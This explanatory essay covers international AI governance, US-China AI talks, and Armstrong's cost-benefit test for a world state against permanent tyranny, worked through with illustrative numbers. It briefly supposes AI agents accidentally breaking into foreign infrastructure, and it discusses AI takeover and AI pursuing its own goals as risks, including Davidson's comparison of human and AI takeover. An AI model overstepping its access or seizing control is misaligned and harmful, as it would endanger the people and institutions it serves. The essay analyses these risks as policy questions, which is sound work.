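The first Global Dialogue took place in Geneva in July 2026, and the second will follow in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) explains that its co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also help governments agree on which problems matter most. Countries still disagree about what AI governance should cover and what institutions it needs. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly,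 said that agreement among all 193 members was "almost impossible", as quoted by Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*

The United States was one of only two countries to vote against the panel in February 2026, according to Global Times' *Why the US shows little interest in global AI governance* (2026). Global Times, a Chinese state-run newspaper, accuses Washington of wanting to keep control of the rules. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reports that at a summit in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, while the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, called for more coordination to keep AI under human control.

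The two governments have nevertheless begun to cooperate on narrower problems. Roytburg (2026) reported in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that they held talks on AI in September. At a summit in Washington that month, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents and to hold another dialogue in November. Trump said afterwards that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

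A communication channel between Washington and Beijing could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agents accidentally broke into Chinese infrastructure, Washington would need to convince Beijing quickly that this was not an attack. But the two governments would have to decide what counts as an incident and who answers the call. The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, who considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

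US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi also agreed in Shenzhen that humans should be involved in any major military decision that uses AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). This goes further than a 2024 understanding between Xi and President Biden that humans should control the use of nuclear weapons. The new agreement would be hard to verify, because an attack may look the same from outside whether or not a person approved it. China's account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

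Meanwhile, each country is restricting what the other can obtain. A few days before the Shenzhen summit, the United States tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not resolve the dispute, according to The Straits Times. In 2025, China had answered American tariffs with export controls on rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need. CBS News reported that those controls reduced supplies to the United States and other countries.

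American limits on chip exports may slow AI development in China, but they do not restrict American projects, and the US government can change them at any time. A treaty on dangerous AI would have to bind both countries.

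## How to weigh a safer AI transition against the risk of permanent tyranny

Treaties and deterrence might fail to make advanced AI safe, and a world state might succeed but later become a permanent tyranny. Choosing between these approaches means comparing two kinds of disaster that have never happened. Stuart Armstrong, who worked on the 2013 race model with Bostrom and Shulman, proposed a way to compare them in *Singleton*, an essay on the risks and benefits of world government.

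### Armstrong's test

Armstrong thinks a world government would reduce most of the largest dangers. Nuclear war would become less likely, the world could respond to a pandemic with a single strategy, and workable rules for AI would at least become conceivable. The exception is tyranny, and he counts a permanent despotism as an existential risk because it could ruin humanity's future even if everyone survived. His test is whether a world government would reduce the other existential risks more than it would increase the risk of tyranny.

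Armstrong would accept any world government no worse than today's developed democracies, a deliberately low standard. Libertarians and socialists disagree about the ideal society, but nearly all of them prefer democracy to despotism. Anyone who aimed for an ideal would also have to ask whether it would turn out as well as its supporters hoped, and he considers those supporters the least reliable judges.

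Some people might reject any world government that lacked a particular feature, such as American-style freedom of speech. Armstrong points out that some of today's democracies probably lack it too, and asks whether life there is so bad that human extinction would be better. Anyone who thinks it isn't still has to weigh the probabilities.

He also warns that even if complete government transparency made tyranny less likely, a transparent world state might be better than a secretive one but still worse than no world state. For example, suppose that a world state would reduce other existential risks by 4 percentage points. If transparency cut the added risk of tyranny from 5 points to 3, the world state would reduce total existential risk instead of increasing it. If transparency cut the added risk from 9 points to 6, the world state would still increase the total.

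A reader objected that transparency matters anyway, because people who campaign for a world state should want the best one they can get, and its early rules may last. This is true, but Armstrong was asking whether to have a world state at all.

### Whether conflict would just move inside the state

The most serious objection to the essay came from a reader who doubted that a world government would deal with existential risks effectively. Uniting every country would automatically end only the conflicts between states, which would probably become conflicts between interest groups inside one state. Countries already face secession, ethnic violence and terrorism, and a world state would have a more varied population than any of them. Even rich democracies mismanage predictable emergencies, such as earthquakes along known fault lines.

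One reply was that warring political parties are usually less dangerous than warring countries. Another was that many countries look after their own forests well, but overfishing has devastated the seas they share, which suggests that a common authority would help. A third questioned this comparison because a government can make one company responsible for one plot of forest, but fish move around, so even a single government might struggle to manage them.

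A large data centre stays in one place and has an owner, like a plot of forest, so a world government could inspect it fairly easily. But a copied model can go anywhere, like fish, and would be hard to control even without borders. So the objection does not rule out a world state changing AI risk, but removing borders would not by itself reduce that risk.

### The test as an inequality

Four quantities are enough to write the test down:

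- a is the chance of an AI catastrophe as bad as human extinction.
- t is the chance of a lasting tyranny.
- s is how bad that tyranny would be compared with extinction. At s = 0.5 it would be half as bad, and at s = 1 equally bad.
- c is the chance that the attempt to create a world state causes a catastrophe as bad as extinction, for example through nuclear war.

A subscript 0 stands for a world without a world state, and 1 for a world with one. The expected harm is a₀ + st₀ without a world state and a₁ + st₁ + c with one. A world state comes out ahead if

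a₀ − a₁ > s(t₁ − t₀) + c

The left side is the reduction in AI risk. The right side is the added harm from tyranny and from the transition.

Suppose a world state would lower the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 6% and raise the chance of lasting tyranny from 2% to 7%. These numbers are invented to show how the test works.

| Badness of tyranny (s) | Transition risk (c) | Reduction in AI risk | Added harm | World state ahead? |
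|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 4 points | 2.5 points | Yes |
| 1 | 0 | 4 points | 5 points | No |
| 0.5 | 2% | 4 points | 4.5 points | No |

With no transition risk, the answer changes from yes to no at s = 0.8. With a 2% transition risk, it changes at s = 0.4. Two people who agree on every probability could therefore still disagree about a world state, because one thinks tyranny is worse than the other does.

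The transition risk matters even more if the attempt might fail, because the world would face the danger either way but would benefit only if the attempt succeeded. At s = 0.5, the world state in the example is worth 1.5 points before counting the transition. With a 10% chance of success, the attempt would be worth 0.15 points on average, so any transition risk above 0.15% would make it a mistake. Bostrom warned that creating a singleton by force could be especially risky while its opponents were still powerful, although trying to prevent one could sometimes be harmful too.

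### What experts expect from concentrated power

For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 AI experts about 24 risks. They used the Delphi method, in which experts see each other's anonymous ratings and reasons and can then revise their own. In three rounds between September and November 2025, the experts estimated the chance that each risk they knew well would cause catastrophic harm by 2030. They gave one estimate assuming that governments and companies carried on as before, and another assuming that governments and companies took practical, affordable precautions.

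| Risk | No new precautions | Practical precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentrated power | 18.0% | 11% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |

The experts therefore considered concentrated power about as dangerous as AI races. The figures are too uncertain for an exact ranking, because the 95% confidence interval for concentrated power runs from 12% to 25%. When all the experts named up to three risks that worried them most, 23.5% included concentrated power, which put it second behind weapons and cyberattacks.

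The experts expected practical precautions to cut the danger from racing by more than half, but the danger from concentrated power by only about two-fifths. This slightly weakens the case for a world state, because racing is the danger that political union seems best suited to reduce, and the experts thought less drastic measures would reduce it a lot. However, Saeri and colleagues did not specify the precautions, so some experts may have imagined much stronger ones than others did.

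The 18% is a poor estimate of t₀, the chance of lasting tyranny without a world state. The survey's definition of concentrated power includes the unequal distribution of AI's benefits, and only 80 of the experts reported expertise in the subject. A "catastrophic" outcome could be more than a million deaths, a loss of more than $100 billion or a permanent authoritarian regime, so some experts may have been thinking mainly of financial losses. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that a permanent authoritarian regime might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths.

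The other figures cannot serve as a₀, because a million deaths is far from extinction. People who volunteer for a survey about AI risks may also be unusually worried about them. Saeri and colleagues cite a forecasting tournament whose participants put the chance of human extinction from AI this century at roughly 3%. If a₀ were 3% and a world state still raised the chance of tyranny by 5 percentage points, the world state would fail the test at any s above 0.6, even if it eliminated the AI risk.

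### How the risk of tyranny adds up

Estimates of lasting tyranny are even rougher. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* puts the chance at under 1% for the next century, or more exactly 0.3%. It multiplies the 5% chance of success by two other guesses: a 25% chance that technology makes permanent rule possible and a 25% chance that someone attempts it. *David Althaus's Shortform* quotes the estimate as about 1 in 30,000, roughly a hundredth of the 0.3% figure. Althaus thinks a totalitarian regime is considerably more likely than this to control a significant part of humanity's future, and he suspects that part of the disagreement is about how strongly other countries would resist.

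The two risks also last for different lengths of time. Caplan's guess of 25% under a single government covers a thousand years, while the arrival of advanced AI might be dangerous for only a few decades. A world state could become a tyranny in any year it existed. At s = 0.5 and with no transition risk, the 4-point reduction in AI risk would justify raising the chance of tyranny by up to 8 points. If a world state added a 0.1% chance of tyranny each year, it would reach that limit after about 83 years.

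The yearly risk might fall as the state aged. Armstrong concluded from an informal look at history that dictatorships are not very stable, that regimes are most likely to get worse just after a violent or dramatic change, and that severe turns for the worse become unlikely after the first few generations of leaders. If the yearly risk began at 0.1% and declined steadily, halving every 50 years, the total risk would never rise above about 7%, and the world state would pass the test however long it lasted.

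Armstrong did not put much weight on this evidence, because history offers no example of a large, isolated and recent democracy. He wondered whether Britain would have become more democratic in the nineteenth century without revolutionary France nearby. The American philosopher Sidney Hook (1962) gave a reason to expect a world tyranny to last longer than earlier ones. People who resisted Hitler relied on countries that were still free or hostile to him, but a regime with a monopoly on nuclear weapons could threaten to destroy any community that sheltered resistance fighters.

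To get better numbers, Armstrong proposed breaking the problem into smaller questions, such as whether surveillance leads to more repression. Researchers could build a model for each question from the history of some countries and test it on others. He wanted them to choose their methods in advance so that they could not adjust the models to get the answer they wanted. He also cited the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that political experts predict badly and that some simple algorithms do better.

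### Whether tyranny would be as bad as extinction

Even perfect forecasts wouldn't determine s, the badness of permanent tyranny relative to extinction. 80,000 Hours describes a world trapped under totalitarian rule, with very little hope of recovery, as a fate as bad as extinction or even worse, which implies an s of 1 or more. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today might choose a much lower number, because most people would probably rather live under a dictator than die. Someone who cares mainly about future generations might put s close to 1, since either disaster could destroy most of the future's potential value. If life under the regime were worse than no life at all, s could be well above 1.

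On a related question, Davidson (2025) leans towards the view in his title, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*. He argues that developers reward AI systems for being kind and honest, while evolution often favoured selfishness in people. A person who seized control of the world would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be sadistic or vengeful.

Davidson also gives reasons to think a human takeover would be better than an AI takeover. If an AI took over, its training must have failed at least in part, and its values might be far stranger than any human's. A human ruler with enormous wealth and no rivals might have little reason to mistreat people. A reader on LessWrong, a forum where the essay also appeared, recalled that several people there had thought about the question and concluded that a human takeover would probably be better.

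An AI takeover might leave people alive or create a future with some value. That possibility makes reducing AI risk worth less than the inequality implies, so a world state would have to reduce that risk by more to justify the added risk of tyranny.

During the Cold War, people similarly argued about whether nuclear war would be worse than Soviet rule. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell recalled in his autobiography that Sidney Hook thought Soviet rule over the world would be worse than human extinction. Russell was horrified when Eleanor Roosevelt expressed the same view in a BBC discussion. The Soviet Union's later collapse is a reason not to assume that a tyranny will be permanent, although Soviet rule over the whole world might have lasted much longer.

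### Comparing a world state with other options

Hook called it "patently absurd" that nuclear war and surrender were the only alternatives. He thought the balance of terror might last until countries agreed to disarm under proper controls. Countries today also have options besides a world state and an uncontrolled AI race, so a₀ should describe the best divided world that people could realistically achieve. If a treaty could cut the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 7% without making tyranny more likely, a world state that cut it to 6% would lower the risk by only one more percentage point and would fail the test even at s = 0.5.

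One of Armstrong's readers suggested a global body that would deal only with existential risks and not be a sovereign government. It could make dangerous research visible everywhere, so that other countries could help stop a project that its own government could not or would not control. If such a body lowered the chance of an AI catastrophe from 10% to 8% and raised the chance of tyranny from 2% to 3%, it would be worth 1.5 points at s = 0.5, the same as the world state in the example. At s = 1 it would still be worth one point, while the world state would do more harm than good. The reader was unsure whether such a body could restrain countries that were at war with each other.

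### A world state that comes too late

A world state can make the arrival of advanced AI safer only if it forms in time to control AI development, and the inequality assumes that it would. Armstrong assumed this too, since he expected a democratic world government to be a transitional stage before AI. But countries could take decades to unite by consent, and in Forethought's scenario an AI project becomes a world government only after it has built AGI.

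A world state that came too late to affect the first advanced AI systems could still reduce later dangers, such as misuse or a war fought with AI weapons. Suppose the first systems accounted for 7 of the 10 points of AI risk and later dangers for the other 3. If the world state cut only the later dangers, by the same 40% as in the example, it would save 1.2 points. Even with no transition risk, it would then pass the test only if s were below 0.24.

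Armstrong's point about design would also matter more if a world state came late. If a dominant AI project were going to govern the world anyway, people could no longer avoid a world state, but they could still influence which kind they got. Showing that a transparent government is better than a secretive one would then be very useful.

Governments may face a smaller version of this choice much sooner, when they decide whether to merge Western AGI projects into one. A merger would end the race between those projects, but Forethought notes that it might lead China to speed up and might provoke larger attacks earlier. It would also leave no other Western project to limit the merged project's power. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* finds the overall effect very unclear and tentatively guesses that a merger would be bad because it would concentrate power. It recommends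 making either arrangement safer instead of pushing for a merger.
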